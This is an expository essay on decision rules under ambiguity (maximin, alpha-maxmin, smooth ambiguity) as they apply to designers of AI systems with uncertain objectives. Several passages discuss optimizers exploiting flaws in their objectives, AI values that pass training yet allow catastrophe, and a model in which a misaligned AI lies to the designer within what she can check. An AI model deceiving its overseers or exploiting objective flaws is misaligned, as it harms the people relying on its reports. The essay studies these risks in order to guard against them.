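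In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) explain a conflict between two principles. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that looked best beforehand. Consequentialism means ignoring what would have happened in states that one can now rule out. Anyone who satisfies both, however the information arrives, also satisfies the sure-thing principle. The paper quotes Siniscalchi's summary that a modeller who also wants to represent ambiguity attitudes in full generality "can essentially pick any two out of three".

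A partial remedy is to use only credal sets that Epstein and Schneider called rectangular. Such a set combines every possible probability of the news with every possible probability given the news. In the urn, the chance that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. Combining them freely lets the chance of red range from 1/9 to 1, although it is known to be 1/3. The lowest chance of winning bet IV is then zero, so the person prefers III. Her choices are now consistent, but they no longer show the Ellsberg pattern that the credal set was supposed to explain, and the set no longer fixes the chance of red at 1/3.

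The critique appeared with several replies in a 2009 special issue of Economics and Philosophy. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) answered that consistency is only part of rationality. A person who stays certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, breaks none of Savage's axioms. They also describe a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree, and the best decision at a probability of 90% differs from the best decision at 20%. Picking 90% just to satisfy the axioms would be a poor justification for a war. The government could instead keep to a default such as peace, or plan for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that defaults encourage status quo bias and that maximin violates the sure-thing principle, a principle they find appealing. They conclude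 that there may be no perfectly rational choice in such cases, only more and less rational ones.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed with the critics about the existing accounts of Ellsberg's choices. He proposed seeking choices that are robust to ambiguity rather than choices that avoid it, and accepted that they will depend on context and break the usual consistency conditions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) conceded in their *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

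The critics are more persuasive about repeated choices, because an agent who understands that she is paying to avoid information will find that hard to defend. Their arguments are less helpful to a designer who must make a single decision with credences she cannot justify. If she can commit to a whole policy in advance, most of the dynamic objections become much weaker, because she no longer revises her plan as she learns more.

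### Knightian uncertainty on the forums

A similar argument took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, about Knightian uncertainty, a term for ambiguity named after the economist Frank Knight. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued against maximin over credal sets in *Knightian uncertainty*, claiming that the rule doesn't even provide the caution that attracts people to it.

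His example has two boxes, each with two drawers, and a player who must choose a drawer without knowing which box it is in. Drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 in either box, but a 1% chance of winning over $99,000 brings its expected value to $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B pays $2 for certain in the first box and $10 for certain in the second. If the player has no probability for which box it is, the lowest expected value is $3 for A and $2 for B, so the rule selects A, which almost always loses $1,000. This happens because the rule is cautious only about unknown probabilities and uses expected value for known ones. With a wide enough credal set, the rule can also be absurdly cautious. Suppose a tennis match is over and a bettor's credence that Anabel won could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the rule, the bettor would refuse a bet on either player, even at odds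 of a billion to one.

Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would take a certain $100 over a gamble that pays $101 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing him $898. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but to him the risk of losing $898 outweighs the extra dollar. If the figures were units of utility, he would take the gamble, since they would already account for how bad the loss would be.

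This works well for money but is less helpful for uncertain objectives, where the entries in the table are already supposed to be values and the designer is unsure they are the right ones. If A's score of −200 under H3 is accurate, it needs no adjustment. If it isn't, the designer either has an estimation problem of the kind that shrinkage addresses or doesn't know how wrong the score might be.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, traced many miscommunications about AI risk to a related disagreement. Some people report their probabilities for unprecedented events directly, while others think no available method could justify such numbers. The second group may be objecting to the number itself and not to the precautions derived from it.

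### When the list of hypotheses may be wrong

Soares says he would play defensively against an adversary, and that doing so maximizes expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly call ambiguity aversion a rational response when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and suggest that people in Ellsberg's experiment carry over a habit that serves them well in such situations. Even without hostile intent, a strong optimizer with a flawed objective puts its designer in a comparable position, because its search tends to find the flaw.

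The strongest reason to depart from expected value in AI is that the credences or the list of hypotheses may be wrong in ways that the search for the best action will find. Suppose the running example omits a hypothesis under which A scores −1,000 and B scores 0. A's expected score on the listed hypotheses is only three points higher than B's, so a credence of about 0.3% on the missing hypothesis would put B ahead. The designer could add a column for whatever she has overlooked, but she could not learn from evidence about H1, H2 and H3 whether its credence should be 0.1% or 1%. When many actions compete, the winner is especially likely to be one whose lead depends on a credence like this.

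A 2026 theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports part of this argument. It compares a capable optimizer with a policy chosen without any information. For a coding agent at a company that runs an energy grid, that baseline is the value of the grid as people manage it today, because an agent that did nothing or acted at random would rarely change anything important, and it would take competence to do much worse. But the theorem covers an agent that treats a single objective as settled. An agent with correct credences about the true objective that used everything it knew to maximize expected value could not do worse on average than the uninformed policy, because that policy would be one of its options. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against misplaced certainty than against maximizing expected value.

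*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how closely an AI's values must match human ones to rule out disaster. In its simplest model, every state of the world has a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only a limit on the share of states where the AI's values differ from human ones. If people regard no state as perfect, a single state that the AI values wrongly is enough to allow a catastrophic outcome.

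| Outcome | Human value | Possible AI value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes and still causes the crash. When people regard some states as perfect, the AI must be wrong about all of those and at least one more to be dangerous. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the smallest dangerous error rate is 10.1%. These theorems prove that catastrophic values could pass the test, but they don't show how likely training is to produce such values, so they can't by themselves settle how much weight the worst case should get.

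The railway example also suggests that pessimism is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose the system is unsure which of the two columns is right and maximizes expected value. It will cause the crash only if its credence in the wrong column is above 0.9, so even a modest credence in the right one prevents the crash. This protection depends on scores being capped at 1. If the crash could score 100 in the wrong column, a 1% credence in that column would be enough to cause it, whereas maximin would still send both trains straight. Pessimism is therefore most useful when an unlikely hypothesis can assign enormous value to an outcome.

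If the right column is missing, neither rule helps, because maximin over a list that contains only the wrong column also chooses the crash. Guarding against an omission requires an assumption from outside the list, such as that unfamiliar actions could be very bad while familiar ones are probably about as good as they have been so far. Marklund and colleagues' baseline gives that assumption some support where doing nothing is safe, but it would be a poor guide for a system already controlling something, such as a train approaching a junction.

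For similar reasons, these researchers mostly recommend limiting optimization instead of changing how a system weighs its hypotheses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that even a perfectly specified objective would not be enough, because limited data, model size and computing power leave a gap between the objective and what the trained system does, and nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions, such as the best 10%, instead of the single best one. This partly protects against errors that nobody has listed, because a quantilizer is less likely to choose the one action that exploits them. But if the top fraction contains ten actions and one is disastrous, the quantilizer will still choose it a tenth of the time. A pessimistic rule can avoid that action completely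 if the action is bad under at least one hypothesis on the list.

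## Weighting the worst and best cases: alpha-maxmin

A designer who decides to give the worst case extra weight next needs a formula for doing so. One widely used formula balances the worst case against the best. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for situations where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. His rule gives each action the score

α × (worst value) + (1 − α) × (best value)

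and picks the action with the highest score. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, A scores 100 − 300α, B scores 60 − 80α and C scores 30 − 10α, so the rule picks A up to α = 0.18, B from there to 0.43, and C above that.

These scores don't depend on the credences, but they do depend on where each scale's zero point is set, as maximin does. If every entry in H3's column were 100 higher, the rule would pick C up to α = 0.67 and B above that, so raising α would move the choice away from C instead of towards it.

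### Why only the extremes count

The rule also ignores every score between the best and the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of Hurwicz's argument for ignoring them, based on four axioms.

1. Preferences are transitive.
2. An action that is at least as good under every hypothesis is at least as good overall, and one that is better under every hypothesis is better overall.
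3. Moving an action's scores from one column to another makes no difference.
4. If neither of two actions distinguishes between two hypotheses, merging those columns does not change the preference.

With three hypotheses, the actions (100, 100, −200) and (−200, −200, 100) each have equal values in the first two columns, so by the fourth axiom they compare the same way as (100, −200) and (−200, 100). These differ only in the order of the columns, so they are equally good, and so are the original actions. Reordering the columns of the second original action gives (100, −200, −200), which is therefore as good as (100, 100, −200). By the second axiom, for any x from −200 to 100, (100, x, −200) is at least as good as (100, −200, −200) and no better than (100, 100, −200). Since those two are equally good, the value of x doesn't affect how good the action is.

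Kenneth Arrow later helped refine the result, and his joint paper with Hurwicz, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, online edition 2011), presents it as a way to characterize complete ignorance. The axioms require only that an action be preferred if both its worst case and its best case are better. They don't imply a weighted average, let alone a value for α, so the weights could change with the gap between the worst and best cases.

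The axioms also make the action (100, 100, −200) exactly as good as (100, −200, −200), although the first is never worse and is much better under the second hypothesis. They therefore contradict the ordinary principle that such an action should be strictly preferred. A designer with even rough credences can easily reject the third axiom. She thinks H1 is much more probable than H3, so it matters to her which column holds the −200.

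### Hurwicz's rule over a credal set

Rough credences can enter the rule through a credal set. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, analysed this version, which economists call alpha-maxmin. It replaces an action's worst and best values with its lowest and highest expected values over the set. If the credence on H3 lies between 0.05 and 0.2, and H1 stays twice as probable as H2, the expected value ranges from 24 to 66 for A, from about 41 to 53 for B, and from 28 to 29.5 for C. Alpha-maxmin never picks C, and it picks A up to α = 0.43 and B above that.

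Ghirardato and colleagues kept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maximin except uncertainty aversion. They proved that anyone who satisfies the remaining axioms values each action between its lowest and highest expected values over a credal set determined by her preferences. Her weight on the lowest value can differ between actions, but it must be the same for two actions if ranking the distributions by expected value gives the same order for both. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which the weight is the same for every action.

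At α = 1 the rule is maximin over the credal set. At α = 0 it judges each action by the distribution most favorable to it, which is extreme optimism rather than expected value. Moderate values of α are therefore less cautious than they sound. Suppose the example also included an action G that scores 400 under H2 and −100 under H1 and H3. Its expected value is 50, slightly below A's. Hurwicz's original rule picks G for every α up to about 0.76, so a designer would choose G even if she gave the worst case half the weight and thought she was being careful. The best-case term also rewards any action whose very high score comes from an error in one hypothesis, and a strong search tends to find such actions.

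### A mixture that starts at expected value

A rule that does run from expected value to maximin gives each action the score

(1 − ε) × (expected value) + ε × (worst value).

In the running example, A scores 52 − 252ε, B scores 49 − 69ε and C scores 29 − 9ε. The rule picks A only up to ε = 0.016, B from there to 0.33, and C above that. It never picks G.

This mixture is the same as maximin over a particular credal set, which economists call ε-contaminated. The set contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)p + εq, where p is the designer's credences and q is any distribution over the hypotheses. The expected value of an action is (1 − ε) times its expected value under p plus ε times its expected value under q. The worst q puts all its weight on the hypothesis where the action does worst, which gives the formula above. With ε = 0.1, the credence on H1 ranges from 0.54 to 0.64, on H2 from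 0.27 to 0.37, and on H3 from 0.09 to 0.19. The lowest expected values are 26.8 for A, 42.1 for B and 28.1 for C.

With the contaminated set, a person can think of ε as the share of her credence that she would not be surprised to find in the wrong place. Ellsberg's weighted average had the same structure, except that his worst case came from a limited set of distributions. When the worst case ranges over all distributions, an observer can work out ε from a person's choices, because the choices determine the contaminated set, whose lowest credences add up to 1 − ε (here 0.54 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.9). If the worst case comes from a smaller set, the choices no longer determine the parameters.

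The two rules can be combined by applying alpha-maxmin to the contaminated set. The score becomes

(1 − ε) × (expected value) + ε × [α × (worst value) + (1 − α) × (best value)].

Setting ε = 1 gives Hurwicz's rule, and setting α = 1 gives the mixture. ε describes how little the designer trusts her credences, and α describes how she responds to that distrust. With ε = 0.1, the combined rule picks A for α up to 0.30 and B above that.

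### Different values of α, identical choices

A person's choices alone do not support reading the credal set as the amount of ambiguity she perceives and α as her caution about it. In the table below, E is the safeguard from the previous section, which scores 200 if H3 is right and 0 otherwise.

| α | Credence on H3 | A: lowest and highest expected value | A: score | E: lowest and highest expected value | E: score |
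|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0875 to 0.1625 | 34.5, 55.5 | 34.5 | 17.5, 32.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 24, 66 | 34.5 | 10, 40 | 17.5 |
| 0.65 | 0 to 0.25 | 10, 80 | 34.5 | 0, 50 | 17.5 |

Each action gets the same score in all three rows, because the score depends only on the midpoint of the range and on its width multiplied by 2α − 1, and that product is 0.075 in every row. A designer who reports α = 0.65 and one who reports α = 1 may therefore behave identically.

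Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out exactly which pairs of α and credal set fit the same choices. Apart from special cases, choices determine whether α is above or below one half, but usually not its value. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that the values of α that fit a given set of choices form a closed interval. The credal set has to grow as α approaches one half, and the interval ends when the set reaches a distribution that gives some hypothesis probability 0. In the table, the credence on H3 reaches 0 at α = 0.65.

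The ambiguity matters once a system learns something. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. In one description, α is 1 and the probability of state 1 lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In the other, α is 3/4 and the probability lies between 1/6 and 5/6. States 2 and 3 are always equally probable. Both descriptions produce the same choices, and both value a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at 1/3. Suppose the system then learns that state 3 is false and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. The bet is now worth 0.5 under the first description and about 0.44 under the second, so the system would choose the bet over a guaranteed 0.47 under the first but take the guaranteed 0.47 under the second. Its designer cannot find out which it will choose by testing its behavior before the update.

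### Separating settled comparisons from forced ones

Frick and colleagues solve this by using more information than choices alone provide. They distinguish the comparisons a person regards as uncontroversial from the choices she makes when she has to pick something. One action is uncontroversially at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in her credal set. The uncontroversial comparisons reveal the set, and the forced choices then reveal α.

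The security-potential dominance axiom connects the two kinds of preference. One action is more secure than another if its lowest expected value is at least as high, which means it uncontroversially matches every guaranteed value that the other matches. It has more potential if its highest expected value is at least as high. Under the axiom, a person should choose an action that is both more secure and has more potential than the alternative. Together with standard axioms on both kinds of preference, this implies alpha-maxmin with a unique credal set and, unless the set contains only one distribution, a unique α. A stronger axiom, which requires choosing a guaranteed value whenever the alternative is not uncontroversially better, implies that α is 1.

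Suppose the designer considers all credences on H3 from 0.05 to 0.2 possible and would be just as happy with a guaranteed 17.5 as with the safeguard E. Since the expected value of E ranges from 10 to 40 over these credences, α must be (40 − 17.5)/(40 − 10) = 0.75. When α is fixed this way, a higher value means more caution, even between people with different credal sets.

The axiom is more questionable than it looks. It requires choosing A over E, because A has both a higher lowest value (24 against 10) and a higher highest value (66 against 40). But E is better whenever the credence on H3 is above 1/6, which the designer considers possible. She might reasonably object that A and E do well in different circumstances, and that comparing only their extremes ignores this. The axioms also allow α to change in any way after new evidence arrives, unless one adds a condition that keeps it fixed.

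Another interpretation treats the rule as a compromise between two selves. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) gives each self its own preferences and derives alpha-maxmin as a weighted combination of them. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) instead derives the selves from one person's incomplete preferences, and she follows alpha-maxmin when she has to choose between options that the selves rank differently. In this interpretation, α is the influence of the pessimistic self. This makes α easier to understand but doesn't explain why the pessimist should have 75% of the influence instead of 60%.

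### Whether an axiom can pick out one half

Some axioms restrict α, but not in a way that helps much. Ghirardato and colleagues characterized alpha-maxmin by requiring the credal set to be the one revealed by the preferences that stay the same when both actions are mixed with any third action. Later work showed that, with a finite list of hypotheses, this requirement allows only α = 0 or α = 1 if there is any ambiguity, which rules out every compromise between the worst and best cases.

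Hartmann found axioms for every value of α except one half, but the axioms for each value have that number built in. They use mirror-image actions, where one scores high wherever the other scores low, so that an equal mixture of the two has the same value under every hypothesis. If f is at least as good as g under every hypothesis, then moving from g to f is a gain, and so is moving from the mirror image of f to the mirror image of g. One axiom limits the ratio of these gains. For α = 0.75, neither can be more than three times the other. A designer could set α by deciding what ratio she would tolerate, but her opinion about the ratio would probably be no better founded than her opinion about α.

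An α of 0.5 looks like the neutral value, and within the alpha-maxmin family only α = 0.5 satisfies the condition that the average value of two mirror-image actions, judged separately, equals the value of an equal mixture of them. The mirror image of E scores 0 under H3 and 200 otherwise, and mixing the two equally guarantees 100. With α = 0.75 and the credence on H3 between 0.05 and 0.2, E is worth 17.5 and its mirror image 167.5, an average of 92.5. With α = 0.5 they are worth 25 and 175, an average of exactly 100. Under this condition, removing ambiguity by hedging has no value, which gives up the usual reason for departing from expected value.

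Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*, showed that α = 0.5 is not always neutral either. In Ellsberg's urn, where only the split between two colours is unknown, α = 0.5 is the same as expected value with the credence at the middle of its range. With n colours in unknown proportions, the value of α that separates people who seek ambiguity from those who don't is (n − 1)/n.

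As a simplified example, suppose an urn contains three colours in completely unknown proportions, and a ticket on each colour pays 1 if that colour comes up. Each ticket has a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1, so it is worth 1 − α. If tickets cost 1/3 each, anyone with α below 2/3 will buy one. Someone with α = 0.5 would pay up to 0.5 for each ticket in three separate decisions, or 1.5 for a set that always pays exactly 1. With ten colours and tickets at 1/10, anyone with α below 0.9 will buy. A designer who keeps α fixed while adding value hypotheses to her list may therefore turn a cautious rule into a reckless one.

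### When α can be a probability

In one setting, the meaning of α does not depend on taste. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who takes advice from an AI whose objective is either to help her or to harm her. She has to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment, and she gains a point for treating a patient who needs it and loses a point for treating one who doesn't. She knows what share of patients need the treatment, and she can let the AI see an extra attribute, such as a pattern in their heartbeats, that may or may not be related to need. The AI reports how the two are related, and she acts on the report. A hostile AI can lie as long as its report is consistent with the share she already knows.

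She chooses the attribute that maximizes α times her worst-case payoff plus (1 − α) times her best-case payoff. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that α can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates a group of at most 30% of patients from the rest. The AI can persuade her to treat that group but not the others, because too few patients need treatment for at least half of the others to need it. If the group is a share q of all patients, her average payoff per patient is q at best and −q at worst, so the score is q(1 − 2α). She should therefore choose an attribute that separates a group of 30% if α is below one half, and show the AI nothing if α is above one half.

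If 40% need treatment, a hostile AI can lie in more ways. Suppose the attribute splits patients 40/60, and everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group. The AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This claim matches the known total and leads the designer to treat the 60% who don't need it. She can prevent this by choosing an attribute that isolates slightly less than 20% of patients, which limits her possible gain and loss to about 0.2. The best policy is then full access for α below 1/3, the limited attribute between 1/3 and 1/2, and no access above 1/2.

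One half matters here because a correct treatment gains as much as a wrong one loses, and because an attribute could be perfect evidence in either direction. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never completely rule out that need. Even patients treated on a hostile AI's advice then have some chance of needing treatment. If 30% of patients need treatment, full access is best for α below 0.35. Above that, access shrinks gradually until it ends at about 0.71. At α = 0.5, the designer would still let the AI pick out about 16% of patients.

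Reading α as a probability is not quite exact in the main model, because the best case assumes both a helpful AI and a very informative attribute. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang separate the two by adding a weight β for the chance that the facts are unfavourable. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, giving the AI access to a group of size q scores q(1 − α − β), so access is worthwhile only if α and β sum to less than 1. A designer could estimate α by testing the AI, but β reflects her pessimism about a relationship that nobody has measured. The model also leaves out partly aligned systems, which may be the most common case.

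Treating α as a probability makes sense only if the designer expects something, such as a hostile system or a search that exploits errors, to bring about the worst case of whichever action she chooses. A hostile AI would do this for any attribute she picked, so a single event would produce the worst case for every option. An ordinary decision table has no such event. If H3 is right, A gets its worst score but E gets its best, so the probability of H3 cannot serve as α for both.

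## Discounting spread across hypotheses: smooth ambiguity preferences

Alpha-maxmin depends only on an action's lowest and highest expected values. The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses all of the expected values and penalizes spread among them. Klibanoff and colleagues compare two actions under four possible models of the world. One has expected values of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the other has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. The first action's expected value depends less on which model is right, but alpha-maxmin gives both actions the same score for every α.

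### The formula

The smooth model gives each action the score

Σ (credence in the model) × φ(expected value of the action under the model),

where the sum runs over all the models a person considers possible. The expected values take care of ordinary risk within each model, and the credences describe how plausible each model is. The function φ describes how much the person minds not knowing which model is right. If φ is a straight line, the score ranks actions as expected value would with the models averaged together. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as values rise, spread between the models lowers the score.

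In Ellsberg's urn, the models are the possible numbers of black balls. Suppose the number is 0, 30 or 60, with equal credence in each. A bet on black then has a 0, 1/3 or 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on red has a 1/3 chance in every case. Both bets have the same average chance of winning, so a concave φ ranks red higher. It also ranks black-or-yellow above red-or-yellow, and these two preferences together are Ellsberg's pattern.

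Klibanoff and colleagues point out that any set of events can serve as the models, in place of probability distributions, if knowing which event had occurred would settle how the person evaluates acts. They give the event "expert A is the best informed" as an example. A value hypothesis also qualifies, because a designer who knew that H1 was right would rank actions by their scores under H1. So each value hypothesis can replace a model, and the action's score under that hypothesis replaces the expected value.

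Under this reading, φ does not penalize risk with known odds. An action that scores 100 or 0 on a fair coin toss averages 50 under every hypothesis, so its value is 50. An action that scores 100 under one of two equally probable hypotheses and 0 under the other also averages 50, but its value is below 50 when φ is concave.

### The exponential rule in the running example

The most common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−γx), where the coefficient γ sets how sharply φ bends. The rest of this discussion mostly uses θ = 1/γ, because the same formula describes an imagined adversary who faces a penalty of θ per unit of divergence for distorting the credences. A large θ gives a rule close to expected value, and a small θ gives one close to maximin.

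Klibanoff and colleagues proved that, among concave functions, only straight lines and exponentials leave every ranking unchanged when the same number is added to all the entries in the table. With a logarithmic φ, caution decreases as outcomes improve. In their example, a person with a logarithmic φ prefers a prize with a known 18% chance to one whose chance is either 10% or 30%, but switches to the second after a large bonus raises the value of both. People may become less cautious in this way as they become better off. Ozbek's *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido that rejected constant ambiguity aversion and mostly found decreasing aversion. The exponential is still convenient for a machine, which can then choose without knowing how much value is already secure.

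For A, with θ = 100, the calculation takes three steps.

1. Divide each score by −θ and exponentiate. The scores 100, 40 and −200 become e^(−1) = 0.368, e^(−0.4) = 0.670 and e^2 = 7.389.
2. Average these using the credences: 0.6 × 0.368 + 0.3 × 0.670 + 0.1 × 7.389 = 1.161.
3. Take the logarithm and multiply by −θ: −100 × ln 1.161 = −14.9.

The result is the guaranteed score that would be exactly as good as A. The same steps give 45.7 for B and 29.0 for C, so the rule picks B.

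| θ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 52 | 49 | 29 | A |
| 2,000 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 29.0 | A |
| 1,000 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 29.0 | B |
| 100 | −14.9 | 45.7 | 29.0 | B |
| 10 | −177.0 | 3.0 | 28.4 | C |
| 1 | −197.7 | −17.7 | 22.3 | C |
| Maximin | −200 | −20 | 20 | C |

The rule picks A when θ is above about 1,270, B when θ is between about 25 and 1,270, and C when θ is below about 25. Since the rule picks B over a fiftyfold range of θ, a designer facing this table could be very unsure about the right value and still know to choose B.

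Like maximin, the rule needs scales whose levels are comparable across hypotheses. Adding k to every entry in H3's column has the same effect on choices as multiplying the credence on H3 by e^(−k/θ) and rescaling the credences to add up to 1. With θ = 100, adding 100 to that column is equivalent to cutting the credence from 0.1 to about 0.04.

### Why the ends are expected value and maximin

For small γ, e^(−γv) is close to 1 − γv, so its average over the hypotheses is close to 1 minus γ times the expected value. The logarithm of a number near 1 is roughly that number minus 1, which here is −γ times the expected value. Multiplying by −1/γ gives approximately the expected value.

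For large γ, let m be the action's lowest score under any hypothesis with positive credence, and let p be the credence on that hypothesis. The average of the exponentials is at least p·e^(−m/θ), because that is one of its terms, and at most e^(−m/θ), because no score is lower than m. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −θ gives

m ≤ score ≤ m + θ ln(1/p).

As θ shrinks to zero, the upper limit falls to m and the rule becomes maximin. Hypotheses with a credence of zero never enter.

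The upper limit also shows how much influence an improbable hypothesis can have. Suppose θ is 100 and an action scores −3,000 under a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million. That hypothesis lowers the action's expected value by only 0.003, but the rule scores the action below −1,600 however good it is under every other hypothesis. The exponential can therefore penalize an action for a remote possibility nearly as heavily as maximin does if the loss is large compared with θ.

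### Mean minus variance

Writing each score as the mean plus a deviation d shows what the rule penalizes. The average of e^(−γd) is approximately 1 + γ²V/2 − γ³S/6, where V is the variance and S is the average cubed deviation, which is negative when the long tail is on the bad side. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/γ gives

score ≈ mean − (γ/2) × variance + (γ²/6) × S.

Dropping the last term leaves the mean minus γ/2 times the variance. This approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2010) derived the corresponding approximation for investors in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, and variance penalties on reward models have the same form.

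A's scores have a variance of 7,776 and B's have a variance of 549. The variance approximation puts the switch from A to B at θ = 1,205, close to the exact value of 1,270, because both penalties are small there. It puts the switch from B to C at about 13.5 instead of 25. The error is worst for A. At θ = 100 the approximation gives A a score of 13.1, better than doing nothing, while the exact score is −14.9. Adding the third term brings the estimate to −12.5. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) obtains the same third term in a general expansion.

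This matters because strong search tends to find actions like A. The variance formula is too lenient on such actions at moderate values of θ and too harsh at very low values. At θ = 10, it gives A about −337, although A can never score less than −200.

Variance also penalizes good surprises. The safeguard E scores 200 under H3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 20 and its variance is 3,600. For any θ below 90, the variance formula ranks E below doing nothing, even though E is never worse than doing nothing and is better if H3 is right. The exact rule always gives E a positive score (5.2 at θ = 50).

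### Small changes in credences and stakes

Economists describe maximin and alpha-maxmin as kinked because the weight on a hypothesis jumps when a different hypothesis becomes the worst. Under the exponential rule, a small change in a score or credence changes the weights only a little. At θ = 100, the rule gives H3 an effective credence of about 64% when evaluating A and about 19% when evaluating B.

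Suppose the credence on H3 falls while H1 stays twice as probable as H2. Maximin picks C until the credence reaches exactly zero, then switches to B. The exponential rule with θ = 100 picks C above 30%, B between 30% and 1.6%, and A below that. The two actions have equal scores at each switching point, so a slightly wrong credence there does little harm by the rule's own standard. The same is true of expected value, but it switches between A and B at 11.5%, very close to the estimate of 10%, while the exponential rule switches between them at 1.6%, well away from the estimate.

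Smooth rules also differ from maximin in that their choices can depend on the size of the stakes. If every score in the table were divided by 100, maximin would still choose C, but the exponential rule with θ = 100 would choose A, because the division has the same effect as raising θ to 10,000. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives examples in which the smooth model departs substantially from expected value only when the stakes are large, and contrasts this with maximin.

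That seems sensible for a single decision but is a weakness in a system that makes many. If the system faces a hundred small copies of the table and handles them separately, it picks A every time and loses 200 in total if H3 is right. If it considers them together, the stakes are those of the original table and it picks B. A designer who uses the exponential rule should therefore apply it to the total value of a policy, because applying it to each step could remove nearly all the caution.

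### The dispute over what φ measures

Klibanoff and colleagues presented the separation of beliefs from attitudes as a main advantage of their model. The credences were meant to capture how much ambiguity a person faces, and φ how much she dislikes it. Epstein (2010) disputed this with two thought experiments in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*.

In the first, a draw from one urn determines the contents of another. The first urn holds three balls, one labelled r and the other two labelled b or g in unknown proportion. If r is drawn, the second urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If b is drawn, it gets one red and two blue, and if g is drawn, one red and two green. People can bet on the label or on the colour drawn from the second urn. Someone who dislikes ambiguity should show Ellsberg's pattern in both kinds of bet. But if the labels are treated as the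 models, the smooth model applies ordinary expected utility to bets on them, so the pattern can appear only in bets on colour. Epstein thought this was backwards, because the labels are if anything more ambiguous than the colours. Blue has at least a one in nine chance, while there may be no ball labelled b.

He then enlarged the first urn to 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and imagined telling the person that there are at least 20 balls with each of the other two labels. A bet on blue should now be more attractive to her because she knows more about the urn. But by symmetry her credences on the three labels stay at one third each, so only a change in φ could explain the difference. In that case, φ is not a fixed trait that researchers can measure in a laboratory and apply to another problem.

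Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's description omitted part of the uncertainty. The person doesn't know what is in the first urn, so its possible contents should be the models. With six balls, two of them labelled r, there are five possibilities. The chance of drawing b ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing blue from 1/9 to 5/9. A concave φ then produces Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and the pattern is stronger for the labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme possibilities, which changes the credences but not φ.

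Epstein's second experiment has two urns, filled independently, each with 50 balls that are red or blue. He argued that tossing a coin to decide which urn to bet on should be no better than picking one, because the urns don't offset each other. The smooth model cannot accommodate that judgement together with some typical ambiguity-averse choices. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that the coin does help. Suppose each urn has either 15 or 35 red balls, with equal credence. A bet on red from one urn wins with a chance of 0.3 or 0.7. With the coin, the chance is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and half the credence is on 0.5. Alpha-maxmin uses only the lowest and highest chances, which are 0.3 and 0.7 in both cases, so it values the two bets equally. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment, which Mukerji co-wrote, that found ambiguity-averse people do tend to value mixing bets in this way.

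The reply shows that the model can produce the choices Epstein asked for, but the result depends on what the modeller counts as a model. That choice matters a great deal in a decision table. If each value hypothesis takes the place of a model, every action is a bet on which hypothesis is right, like Epstein's bets on labels. The rule is then ordinary expected utility applied to φ of the scores, so it obeys the sure-thing principle and treats a credence of 0.1 on H3 the same whether it comes from years of data or a guess.

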